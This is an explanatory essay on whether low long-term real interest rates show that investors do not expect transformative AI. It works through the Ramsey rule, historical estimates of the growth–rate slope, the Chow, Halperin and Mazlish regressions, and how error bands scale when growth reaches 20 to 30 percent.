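# Whether a weak historical link between growth and interest rates matters if AI makes growth enormous

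## Why would expected growth move interest rates, and what is the dispute?

Interest rates depend partly on how fast people expect the economy to grow. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and when savings are scarce, borrowers have to offer higher interest to get a loan. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this old idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They argued that if investors expected such AI within a few decades, long-term interest rates would be far higher than they are.

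Many economists have looked for a link between growth and interest rates in past data and found it weak, which seems to undercut the inference. Defenders of the inference answer that past growth varied by a few percentage points a year, whereas AI scenarios raise it by nearly thirty, and that a change that large would almost certainly affect bond markets.

### Real rates and inflation-linked bonds

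The nominal interest rate is the rate stated in a loan contract. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5 percent and expects prices to rise by 3 percent expects to gain about 2 percent in purchasing power. Theories of saving use the real rate because people care about what they can consume.

Nobody can observe expected inflation directly. Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so researchers who want a real rate have to estimate the inflation that investors expected, and the estimates differ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when US inflation was falling quickly. A simple statistical forecast from past inflation would have put the coming year's figure at 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. The choice of forecast changes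 the estimated real rate by one percentage point, which is a lot when the rate is only 1 or 2 percent.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid most of this problem. The US has issued its version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. Their interest payments and final repayment adjust for changes in consumer prices, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) explain in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* Anyone can look up the yield on such a bond, which is the annual return from holding it to maturity, and that yield is close to a real interest rate.

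*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines the yield on a bond with a single payment as the annual rate that turns today's price into the promised sum. If a bond costs 44.30 dollars now and promises 100 dollars of today's purchasing power in thirty years, its real yield is 2.75 percent, because 44.30 dollars growing at that rate reaches 100 in thirty years. A lower price would mean a higher yield.

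(These yields are not perfectly clean. They include some compensation for uncertainty about future rates and for the fact that TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds. Chow and colleagues judge the distortions modest. A distortion of half a point would hardly matter against a rise of twenty-eight points, but it would matter a good deal against a rise of one.)

The argument about AI uses long-term yields for two reasons. First, a thirty-year yield reflects conditions over all thirty years, so it can respond now to growth expected to start in year twenty, while a one-year yield cannot. Second, over short periods, interest rates often affect growth rather than the reverse. A central bank that pushes real rates unusually high slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. Chow and colleagues therefore look for the effect of growth on rates only at long horizons, after prices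 and wages have had time to adjust.

### The Ramsey rule

If a person consumes $100,000 worth of goods this year and expects to consume $130,000 worth next year, an extra dollar will do less for her next year than it would now, because she will already have more of what she wants. Economists call the value of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and they usually assume that it falls as consumption rises. In one common version, it is inversely proportional to consumption. An extra dollar next year is then worth 1/1.3 of an extra dollar now, so she needs $1.30 next year to make up for a dollar she gives up today. If she is also slightly impatient and wants 1 percent more for waiting, she needs 1.30 × 1.01, or about $1.31. She will lend at any real interest rate above about 31 percent and borrow at any rate below it.

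If everyone expects their consumption to grow by 30 percent, they cannot all borrow from one another. At an interest rate of 3 percent, everyone would want a loan and nobody would offer one, so the rate would rise until people were content to consume what they had, at about 31 percent (1.30 × 1.01). If they expected growth of 2 percent instead, the same arithmetic (1.02 × 1.01) would put the rate at about 3 percent.

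The general form of this reasoning is the Ramsey rule, which carries the name of the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience, and g is expected annual growth in consumption. The slope, γ (gamma), is how many percentage points the real rate rises when g rises by one point.

The slope comes from how steeply marginal utility falls. Let marginal utility at consumption c be c to the power −γ, so that 1 percent more consumption lowers it by about γ percent. A person who lends one unit now loses c₀ to the power −γ. Next year she receives 1 + r units, each worth c₁ to the power −γ, and she discounts the total by 1 + ρ for impatience. She is indifferent when the loss equals the gain, which gives

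1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

Taking logarithms turns this into the Ramsey rule, which is exact for continuously compounded rates and approximate for ordinary annual ones. For 30 percent growth, the rule gives 31 percent at γ = 1, close to the 31.3 percent from the exact formula. At γ = 2 the rule gives 61 percent and the exact formula 71. At γ = 0 an extra dollar is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so expected growth has no effect on interest rates.

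Economists often report the reciprocal of the slope, 1/γ, which they call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or EIS. It measures how readily people shift consumption between now and later when the interest rate changes. Someone with a low EIS strongly prefers steady consumption and demands a large reward for postponing any of it, so a low EIS means a steep slope. Chow and colleagues give the usual range for the EIS as 0.2 to 2, which corresponds to slopes from 5 down to 0.5, a tenfold range in the one number that determines the size of the effect. In the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin says that macroeconomists tend to place the EIS below one and financial economists above one, and that the literature has not settled the matter.

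Chow and colleagues use σ for the slope in their forum post but for the EIS in their 2023 paper, which makes the two texts easy to misread. If σ = 2, the real rate rises by two points for each point of growth under the post's definition, and by half a point under the paper's. Writing γ for the slope avoids the confusion.

### What low yields are supposed to show

Chow and colleagues base their account of transformative AI on the work of the researcher Tom Davidson, who defines explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in under three. Chow and colleagues set γ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, and assume that everyone knows the growth rate for certain. Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is then 3 percent when growth is 2 percent, and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent.

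If that growth lasted for three decades, the thirty-year bond described above would sell for about three cents instead of 44 dollars. The effect would be large even if the growth started much later. Suppose investors knew that growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then jump to 30 percent. Growth over the life of a thirty-year bond would average about 11 percent, so by the same rule the bond's real yield today would be about 12 percent, while a ten-year bond would still yield 3 percent.

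Actual real yields have been much lower. The US thirty-year real yield averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent. Real yields never exceeded 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues collected. The US thirty-year real yield had risen to 2.75 percent by 31 March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in an interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in twenty years or more, but still within the range of historical norms.

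The forum post allows two readings of the low yields. Investors may be right not to expect transformative AI in the next thirty to fifty years, and their judgment deserves weight because markets are good at pooling information. Or they may be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that yields will rise. Both readings assume that yields would be high if investors did expect transformative AI, and the historical evidence casts doubt on that assumption.

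The simple rule overestimates interest rates even without AI. With ordinary growth of 1.8 percent, it predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent, more than a point above the thirty-year yield at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on how much the rate would change.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws the same conclusion from the same figures. It cites a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent and a thirty-year rate of 1.6 percent, both from May 2023, and calls the one-year figure "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is closely related to transformative AI. The one-year figure is weak support for that claim, and the thirty-year figure is the relevant one, because the rate on a one-year loan gives almost no information about growth in the 2030s.

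Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have kept the core of the argument through later drafts. In their December 2024 draft, they add that, "contrary to other recent findings", higher growth expectations do cause higher long-term real rates. In the 2026 version, which Christensen and Rudebusch cite, they also argue that a risk of human extinction from AI would push rates up.

Central bankers, who mostly have a much milder productivity boom in mind, disagree even on whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast the views of Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, and Kevin Warsh, its chair. Barr expects AI to raise the long-run real rate because firms will want more capital and households that foresee higher wages will save less. Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

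### The objection and the "drown out" reply

The historical objection is older than the debate about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, from 2013 to 2024, that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. One of them, by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, covers very long spans of history. In *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes its finding that demographic and productivity factors "do not represent convincing drivers of real interest rates". His tongue-in-cheek law, which he also set out in Marginal Revolution's *A short disquisition on Cowen's Third Law* (2022), is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong." If expected growth cannot account for past yields, a low yield today is poor evidence about the growth that investors expect.

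Chow and colleagues dispute part of this. They attribute much of the inconsistency in the literature to bad measurement, and they find a positive link between growth and real rates in data from inflation-linked bonds. They grant that many other factors also move real rates, including slower population growth, longer retirements and ageing. But they argue that with AI-driven growth of 30 percent or more, "this massive of an increase in the growth rate would drown out" those factors. The 2023 paper repeats the point in nearly the same words.

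Halperin has since acknowledged that this makes bond yields an imprecise measure of expected growth. In the Future of Life Institute episode, he says he looks only for "giant changes" because he doubts that models of interest rates have much predictive power. He called the argument "a simple gut check" when speaking to the Mercatus Center. Growth of 5 percent would be astounding, he said, but still hard to detect from interest rates, which have risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. Unrelated movements of that size can easily hide the effect of a small acceleration in growth, but they could not hide a rise of twenty-eight points if growth reached 30 percent.

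This argument responds well to the concern that the historical data are noisy, but it assumes that growth raises interest rates and that the effect keeps increasing as growth does. The argument could fail for three reasons.

The slope relating interest rates to growth could be zero or negative, in which case even enormous growth would not raise rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth also brings better goods. If a dollar will buy more satisfying things after AI arrives, people may want to save more until then, and rates could fall. Rates also fall in a model by Caleb Maresca, though through a different mechanism. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate, the real rate on an asset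 free of default risk, drops to nearly zero.

Uncertainty could also limit how far interest rates rise. The jump from 3 to 31 percent assumes that everyone is certain the growth will come. Real investors would put some probability on transformative AI, and a bond also pays out in the futures where it never arrives and a dollar is worth as much as ever. If the chance of arrival before the bond matures is one in five, then even growth fast enough to make the payment worthless to its owner would lower the bond's value today by only about a fifth.

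Finally, the slope could change at high growth. Estimates of γ come from economies whose expected growth moved by a percentage point or two, and applying them to thirty percent growth assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a linear relationship "may not be reasonable for a massive change caused by transformative AI."

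## How weak is the historical link, and in what sense is it weak?

When economists call the link between growth and real interest rates weak, they may mean that the correlation is low, that the slope is small, or that the slope is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. A small slope would directly reduce the effect of very fast growth on interest rates, whereas a low correlation would not, because it may only reflect other influences on rates. If the estimate is imprecise, the true slope could be zero or large.

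### Low correlations, small slopes and imprecise slopes

Suppose that the Ramsey rule is true with a slope of exactly 1, but that central banks, ageing, wars and regulation also push the real rate around. Suppose too that expected growth has a standard deviation (its typical distance from its average) of 0.5 percentage points, while the other influences together have a standard deviation of 2 points. If growth and the other influences are unrelated, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up. Growth contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and everything else contributes 2² = 4. R², the share of the variation in the real rate that growth accounts for, is then

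0.25 / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.06

and the correlation, which is the square root of R², is about 0.24. On a scatterplot the points would look like a shapeless cloud, even though each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by a full point. If expected growth had a standard deviation of 4 points and nothing else changed, R² would be 16/20, or 0.8. The slope would be the same in both cases.

A correlation can also be strong when the effect is small. If only growth moved the real rate, and each percentage point of growth added just 0.05 points to it, the correlation would be perfect but growth would have little effect on the rate.

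Two points is a plausible figure for the other influences. The US ten-year real yield rose from below −1 percent in March 2022 to 1.6 percent at the end of the year, as Chow and colleagues note in their forum post. With a slope of 1, growth expectations could explain that rise only if investors had raised their forecast of average growth over the next decade by more than 2.5 points in nine months.

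The same numbers show why the slope is so hard to estimate. Its standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, is roughly the standard deviation of the other influences, divided by the standard deviation of growth and by the square root of the number of independent observations. Here that is 4/√n. The years from 1890 to 2016 contain only about twelve separate decades, and with twelve observations the standard error is 1.15. Even an estimate of exactly 1 would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cutting the standard error to 0.5, so that a slope of 1 would pass the usual test, would take 64 decades. (Averaging over decades smooths out some of the other influences, so the true position is probably better than this, but not by enough to make twelve observations informative.)

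### How noise in measured growth shrinks the slope

Nobody observes expected growth either. Researchers stand in for it with surveys of forecasters or with the growth that actually occurred, and both contain errors. These errors push the estimated slope toward zero. In some of the years that look like times of high expectations, the measurement was merely too high, and interest rates did not rise in response to a measurement error. Mixing those years with the genuine ones makes the line flatter:

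estimated slope = true slope × variance of true expectations / (variance of true expectations + variance of the noise)

If half of the measured variance is noise, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.5. Using realized growth in place of expected growth can shrink the slope further. Suppose expected growth over a decade has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and actual growth typically differs from the forecast by 1 point because nobody foresees recessions or inventions. Expected growth then accounts for only 0.25/1.25 of the variance in realized growth, so a true slope of 1 appears as 0.2. With the other influences from the earlier example included, R² would be about 0.01.

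This shrinkage can explain an estimate near zero, but random noise does not systematically turn a positive slope into a negative one. Only errors in measured growth cause the shrinkage. Random errors in the measured interest rate lower R² and make the slope less precise, but they distort it only if their size or direction tends to vary with growth.

### The studies that find little or nothing

Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, gathered annual data on 17 countries, some of it going back to 1800. To get each country's real rate, they subtracted expected inflation from the central bank's short-term rate, or the nearest equivalent. They estimated expected inflation by predicting each year's inflation from the previous year's, using an equation fitted to the latest thirty years of data. To study the long run, they averaged growth and real rates over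 whole business cycles or over decades.

*What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (Hamilton 2015) reports correlations between growth and interest rates that change sign when one or two observations are dropped. Across US business cycles from 1969 to 2007, the correlation is negative, but it becomes modestly positive without the short expansion that ended in 1981. Across US cycles from 1873 to 2007, it is 0.23 (R² = 0.05), but it becomes −0.23 without the cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948. Across countries, the correlation between thirty-year averages is 0.42 (R² = 0.18), but it becomes negative without Australia.

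A positive correlation that depends on Australia is weak evidence of a link, but these results are not good evidence of a zero slope either. The correlation of 0.23 in the long US data is almost exactly what the example above produces with a true slope of 1, and a correlation that weak will often change sign when a few data points are removed. Hamilton and colleagues write that the link with growth "seems to have been buried" by other factors, such as financial regulation and bubbles, which describes a low correlation but not necessarily a small slope.

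They also find that the US real rate tends to return to a long-run world rate. If capital moves freely, a country that expects fast growth can borrow abroad at the world rate, so its own rate need not rise much. Comparisons between countries could then show almost no link between growth and interest rates, even if faster growth everywhere would raise rates everywhere.

Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, looked for long-run correlations between the US safe rate and more than twenty variables, mostly using annual data from 1890 to 2016. Their rate is also short-term (the three-month Treasury bill since 1934), minus a forecast of inflation based on recent inflation. Because the world wars strongly influence the results, they repeated the analysis for the years since 1950. The table gives the correlations between ten-year averages, with 90 percent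 confidence intervals, from their online appendix. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for.

| Correlation of the US real rate with | 1890–2016 | 1950–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.15 (−0.42 to 0.12) | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.83) |
| Consumption growth | 0.06 (−0.22 to 0.34) | 0.56 (0.29 to 0.83) |
| World GDP growth | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.34) | 0.05 (−0.41 to 0.51) |
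| Total factor productivity growth | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.39) | −0.23 (−0.61 to 0.14) |
| Growth in labour hours | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.90) |

Over the full period, GDP and consumption growth have almost no correlation with the real interest rate. Since 1950 both correlations are substantial, but they fall to 0.23 for GDP and 0.46 for consumption under another method, which removes all fluctuations shorter than ten years. World growth is no more strongly correlated with the real rate than American growth is, which counts against the idea that global capital markets explain the weak national results.

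The appendix also comes close to estimating the slope itself, which is rarer in this literature. Lunsford and West regressed slow movements in the real rate on slow movements in the combination of variables that should determine it in theory. With an assumed γ of 1, this combination is expected consumption growth minus some terms for the variability of consumption and inflation. If the theory and the assumed γ were right, the coefficient would be 1. For 1951–2016 it was 1.02, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.59. For 1910–2016 it was −0.01, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.33. When they assumed a γ of 2, the 1951–2016 coefficient halved to 0.51. This suggests that the variability terms contribute little and that the slope in the data since 1951 is about 1 whichever γ one assumes.

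These intervals are narrower than the conventional 95 percent intervals, however. The width of the postwar interval, together with an R² of 0.23 and twelve degrees of freedom, implies a standard error of about 0.54, so it must be roughly a 68 percent interval. The 95 percent interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.2. The postwar data therefore fit a slope of 1 very well, but they are also consistent with a slope of zero. Calculated the same way, the 95 percent interval for 1910–2016 would be about −0.7 to 0.7. That would rule out a slope of 1 over the longer period if realized growth were a good measure of expected growth.

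The results for productivity are worse for the theory than those for GDP. Lunsford and West call the negative correlation with productivity growth "striking and puzzling" and do not try to explain it. In *Uncovering the Relationship between Real Interest Rates and Economic Growth*, a study for the US Social Security Administration, Hansen and Seshadri (2013) had already estimated a long-run correlation of −0.20 between real interest rates and productivity growth from long historical series, though they describe the estimate as imprecise. If the sign is right, long periods of low interest rates will tend to come with faster productivity growth, which offsets a little of their cost to pension finances. Lunsford (2017), in *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run*, found a negative correlation for 1914–2016 but one near zero since the Second World War.

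*The real interest rates across monetary policy regimes* (Seoane, 2020) tested monthly US data since the early twentieth century for cointegration, which means that several series can each wander for decades but keep returning to a stable relationship with one another. It found such a relationship between the real rate, the central bank's policy rate and the growth of industrial production, but only after the end of Bretton Woods, the fixed exchange rate system that collapsed in the early 1970s.

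All the studies whose rates are described above use short-term rates or rates that central banks influence heavily. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311-2021* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) instead covers seven centuries of long-term rates. It also found productivity and demography unconvincing as explanations, so switching to long maturities does not by itself make the link appear.

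### The regressions that find a positive slope

Chow and colleagues consider it bad measurement to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, as Lunsford and West did, and as Claudio Borio and co-authors did in another study. They also object to treating old government debt as safe. Schmelzing's historical series, for example, rises sharply during the Napoleonic wars, and they suspect that lenders feared default. If so, the rise is a premium for risk rather than a reward for postponing consumption.

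The November 2023 draft measures the ten-year real interest rate in two ways. The first uses yields on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. The second takes ordinary bond yields in a much larger group of countries and subtracts the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years. These forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a survey firm with data on 89 countries, which also supplied ten-year forecasts of GDP and consumption growth. The independent variable is therefore a direct measure of expected growth, not the growth that happened.

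They ran the regressions in levels, which compares high-growth with low-growth countries and periods, and then in changes, which tests whether a country's real rate rose when forecasters became more optimistic about that country. The slopes were as follows, with R² in brackets.

| Real rate and growth forecast | Levels | Change between surveys | Two-year change | Five-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
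| Inflation-linked bonds, GDP | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.99 (0.06) | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.40 (0.03) |
| Inflation-linked bonds, consumption | 0.65 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.63 (0.10) |
| Ordinary bonds minus surveyed inflation, GDP | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.89 (0.04) |
| Ordinary bonds minus surveyed inflation, consumption | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.23 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.02) | 0.82 (0.08) |

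Every slope is positive, and all but one (the 0.28) differ from zero at the 5 percent level. The slopes average 0.53 across the regressions in changes, or 0.56 with inflation-linked bonds alone. The difference between correlation and slope is especially clear in the regressions on ordinary bonds in levels. The slope there is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.04, so it is small but clearly not zero, even though growth forecasts account for just 1 percent of the variation in rates.

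Taken at face value, these results are also inconsistent with the slope of 1 that Chow and colleagues use in their headline calculation. The estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.08, so it is five standard errors below 1. Survey noise could explain the gap if about 40 percent of the measured variance in expected growth were error. That is possible, because the investors who set bond prices may disagree with the economists who answer surveys, but nobody has measured the error directly.

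If noise in the surveys were the main problem, measuring changes over longer periods should give steeper slopes. Suppose that each survey contains an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while true expectations typically move by 0.2 points between surveys and by 0.6 points over five years. Subtracting one survey from another combines their errors, which adds 0.02 to the variance of the measured change. A true slope of 1 would then appear as 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67, between surveys and as 0.36/0.38, or about 0.95, over five years. The estimates from ordinary bonds do rise in this way, to more than 0.8 at five years, but those from inflation-linked bonds do not. Their slope for GDP falls from 0.99 to 0.40, so noise in the surveys cannot be the whole explanation.

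The correction for default risk may be another reason the slope is only 0.19. Chow and colleagues estimate this risk from the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a government defaults, and assume that bondholders recover 60 percent of their money. If a swap costs 1 percent a year, the implied chance of default is about 2.5 percent a year, because a default destroys only 40 percent of the bond's value. The expected loss is still 1 percent a year (2.5 × 0.4), and this is the correct amount to subtract from the yield. The draft describes subtracting the chance of default itself, which would remove 2.5 points instead of 1. This would make risky countries' rates look too low, which would flatten the slope if risky emerging economies also tend to have higher growth forecasts. However, Chow and colleagues report that the results remain significant and in the same direction when they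 subtract the swap price instead.

Other features of the regressions make the results look stronger than they are. To remove outliers, the draft leaves out observations in which the real rate moved by more than 3 points between surveys or the GDP forecast by more than 0.5. When those observations are included, the signs stay the same, and most but not all of the slopes remain significant. The countries are also far from independent. Bekaert and Ermolov split the yields on inflation-linked and ordinary government bonds into components and find that real rates are the main reason ordinary yields move together across countries. A worldwide fall in real rates would therefore show up in many countries at once, and counting each country as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is. The draft's standard errors allow for observations that resemble earlier ones from the same country,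 but the description includes no allowance for countries moving together.

(The same finding by Bekaert and Ermolov supports the choice of data, though. They find that real rates account for most of the movement in inflation-linked yields, under several ways of measuring expected inflation and the effect of thin trading. If distortions had dominated those yields, the case for preferring them would be much weaker.)

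Causation is harder to establish. A financial crisis can make forecasters gloomier about the next decade while the central bank cuts interest rates to fight the recession. Growth forecasts and rates then fall together, which produces a positive slope even if households never think about how rich they will be in ten years. Chow and colleagues planned to avoid this problem by using announcements of new patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy, but the 2023 draft gives no results from that test. According to the abstract that Climateer Investing reproduced, the causal claim in their December 2024 draft is based on cross-country data on real rates and growth expectations.

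The forum post had made a simpler comparison, between inflation-linked yields and growth over the following ten to twenty years. Chow and colleagues used the fitted line to forecast growth of 2.6 percent in the US, where the ten-year yield was 1.6 percent, and 0.7 percent in the UK, where it was −0.2 percent. On that line, growth rises by slightly more than one percentage point for each point of yield. The slope in the Ramsey rule runs the other way, giving the change in rates for each point of growth. The slopes of the two regressions, growth on yields and yields on growth, multiply to R², which cannot exceed 1. The slope of rates on growth in these data is therefore at most about 0.95, and lower the more scattered the points are.

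Chow and colleagues also plotted nominal interest rates against nominal GDP growth for 39 countries since 1954 and found a strong positive relationship. Inflation raises both, so the plot would slope upward even if real growth had no effect on real rates. They regard this plot as much weaker evidence.

### Which differences matter most?

The two groups of studies differ in the maturity of the interest rate, the measure of expected inflation, the treatment of default, the measure of growth and the period. Chow and colleagues mostly blame how real rates are measured. Lunsford and West's results suggest that the period matters more. They used short-term rates, backward-looking inflation forecasts and realized growth throughout, but still found a slope of about 1 for the years since 1951 and about 0 for the years since 1910. If those methods were enough to hide the relationship, they should have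 hidden it after 1951 too.

The wars are the most likely reason for the difference. Hamilton and colleagues find strongly negative real rates in almost every country during both world wars, and inflation afterwards rose far more than nominal rates did. The Federal Reserve held down yields on US government debt from 1942 to 1951, while households faced rationing and appeals to buy war bonds. The Ramsey rule describes people who freely choose between consuming now and consuming later, so it barely applies to interest rates fixed by a wartime government. Its failure in those years is therefore weak evidence about how a modern bond market would respond to news about growth.

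Bad measurement of expected inflation probably made those years look even stranger. If an equation fitted to wartime inflation predicted more inflation than lenders actually expected, the estimated real rate was too low just when output was abnormal. Unlike random noise, an error related to growth in this way can bias the estimated slope. But Hamilton and colleagues can reasonably defend their broad pattern. Inflation in most countries showed little persistence in the nineteenth century, so nominal rates then were close to real ones. Since the 1950s, the correlation between their quarterly forecasts for the US and the inflation that followed has been 0.95. The wartime collapse in real rates is also too large for any reasonable inflation forecast to remove.

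Maturity matters mainly for the decades when central banks moved short-term rates sharply. The brief US expansion that ended in 1981, which makes Hamilton's recent correlation negative, coincided with very high interest rates that the Federal Reserve imposed to bring down inflation. A thirty-year yield would have reflected that episode less than an overnight rate did. Default risk matters most for the centuries before 1900 and for emerging economies today, and hardly at all for the American results.

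After the time period covered, the most important difference between estimates is probably whether they use realized or expected growth. Bond buyers in 1929 did not foresee the Depression, so a regression that treats it as expected will understate the slope. Surveys of expected growth avoid this error but exist only for recent decades, which were also calmer, so it is hard to separate the benefit of better data from the benefit of a calmer period.

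The recent evidence is also open to doubt, because the US real rate rose from the 1950s to the early 1980s and then fell, and anything else that followed the same path will correlate with it. Growth in labour hours has a correlation of 0.81 with the real rate, compared with 0.61 for GDP growth, and the share of the population aged 40 to 64, when people save most, has a correlation of −0.62. Some of the apparent effect of GDP growth may therefore come from the baby boom, which affected both saving and the workforce. The regressions by Chow and colleagues have a similar problem, since their surveys cover roughly thirty years in which real rates mostly fell. Their five-year regressions for inflation-linked bonds imply that yields would have fallen by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points every five years even if growth forecasts had not changed.

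Neither the wars nor the measurement of real rates fully explains the weak link between productivity growth and real rates. GDP grows when total hours worked rise or when output per hour rises. In postwar data, the real rate has a strong correlation with growth in hours, but no correlation or a slightly negative one with growth in productivity. Under the Ramsey rule, productivity should have the stronger correlation, because higher productivity makes each person richer and a larger workforce may not. Transformative AI would presumably work through productivity, so this historical result should worry defenders of the bond-market argument most. Their best answer is that measured productivity is a poor guide to what households expect to consume, and that consumption growth does have the predicted correlation with the real rate after 1950.

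## What does multiplying a small slope by a very large growth change give?

The defenders' reply is strongest when the growth is certain. Suppose every investor knows that growth will jump from 2 percent to 20 or 30 percent tomorrow and stay there for thirty years. If the real rate rises linearly with growth, the thirty-year real yield rises by the slope times the rise in growth. The table gives the yield increase in percentage points. It also covers growth of 10 percent, because Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even this would "certainly push up interest rates a lot".

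| Slope | Growth of 10% (up 8 points) | Growth of 20% (up 18 points) | Growth of 30% (up 28 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 28 |

A slope of 0.5, close to the average in the regressions on changes by Chow and colleagues, would raise the real yield by 14 percentage points at 30 percent growth. That rise alone is far larger than any real yield in their data. Even a slope of 0.1, which a historical regression could easily miss, would raise the yield on the thirty-year bond from 2.75 to 5.55 percent. Its price would fall from 44.30 dollars to about 20 dollars, a loss of more than half.

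### The break-even slope

The reply fails if the slope is too small for the rise in growth to move yields by at least one percentage point. For a 28-point rise, that threshold is 1/28, or about 0.036. For growth of 20 percent, an 18-point rise, it is 1/18, or about 0.056. Both thresholds are far below the lowest estimate in the 2023 draft, 0.19.

One point is a low threshold, though, because yields often move by more than that for other reasons. The US thirty-year real yield rose 3.15 points, from −0.4 percent at the start of 2022, according to the forum post by Chow and colleagues, to 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026. To move yields by more than that, growth of 30 percent would need a slope above 0.11, growth of 20 percent a slope above 0.18, and growth of 10 percent a slope of nearly 0.4. Halperin's claim therefore needs a fairly steep slope for 10 percent growth but only a shallow one for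 30 percent.

If the slope were only 0.1, thirty years of 30 percent growth would add 2.8 points to the yield, less than it has risen since the start of 2022. Someone who looked only at the yield could not then rule out that investors had come to expect explosive growth. To rule it out, they would have to argue that something else caused the rise.

### Error bands at 20 and 30 percent growth

Multiplying a slope by 28 also multiplies its standard error by 28. The next table shows the results for five estimates from the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues. The ranges are 95 percent intervals, which extend about two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

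| Regression | Slope (standard error) | Rise in yield at 20% growth | Rise in yield at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-linked bonds, GDP, change between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 18 ± 9 | 28 ± 14 |
| Inflation-linked bonds, consumption, five-year change | 0.63 (0.14) | 11 ± 5 | 18 ± 8 |
| Inflation-linked bonds, consumption, change between surveys | 0.50 (0.22) | 9 ± 8 | 14 ± 12 |
| Ordinary bonds, consumption, two-year change | 0.28 (0.15) | 5.0 ± 5.3 | 7.8 ± 8.2 |
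| Ordinary bonds, GDP, levels | 0.19 (0.04) | 3.4 ± 1.4 | 5.3 ± 2.2 |

The estimate of 0.50 implies that interest rates would rise by 2 to 26 percentage points at 30 percent growth. A 2-point rise is about as much as the thirty-year real yield rose during 2022, while a 26-point rise would wipe out almost all the value of a long-term bond.

The defenders need only show that the effect would be too large to miss, so the bottom of each interval matters more to their case than the middle. The slope of 0.19 is therefore better evidence for them than the slope of 0.50, because its interval starts at 3.1 points rather than 1.9. It starts higher because the sample of ordinary bonds is more than four times as large as the sample of inflation-linked ones.

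These estimates are less precise than they look, because real rates in different countries tend to move together. If correcting for this doubled every standard error, the slopes of 0.50 and 0.99 would both be statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the slope of 0.19 would give a rise of between 0.9 and 9.7 points. Noise in the growth surveys, on the other hand, biases the estimated slopes toward zero. If it halved the estimate of 0.19, the true rise at 30 percent growth would be nearly 11 points instead of 5.

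### Slopes of zero or below

None of this helps if the true slope is zero, because zero times 28 is still zero. If the slope is negative, large growth makes matters worse for the defenders. A slope of −0.2 would lower yields by 5.6 points. The sign therefore has to come from somewhere else, either from theory or from data good enough to exclude zero. (The 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues also finds a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realized growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi.)

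Lunsford and West's estimate of the slope for 1910–2016 was close to zero, at −0.01, but its 95 percent interval ran from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. For a 28-point rise in growth, that interval implies anything from a fall in yields of about 20 points to a rise of about 20 points. The estimate does not support the defenders, but it also does not show that enormous growth would leave yields unchanged.

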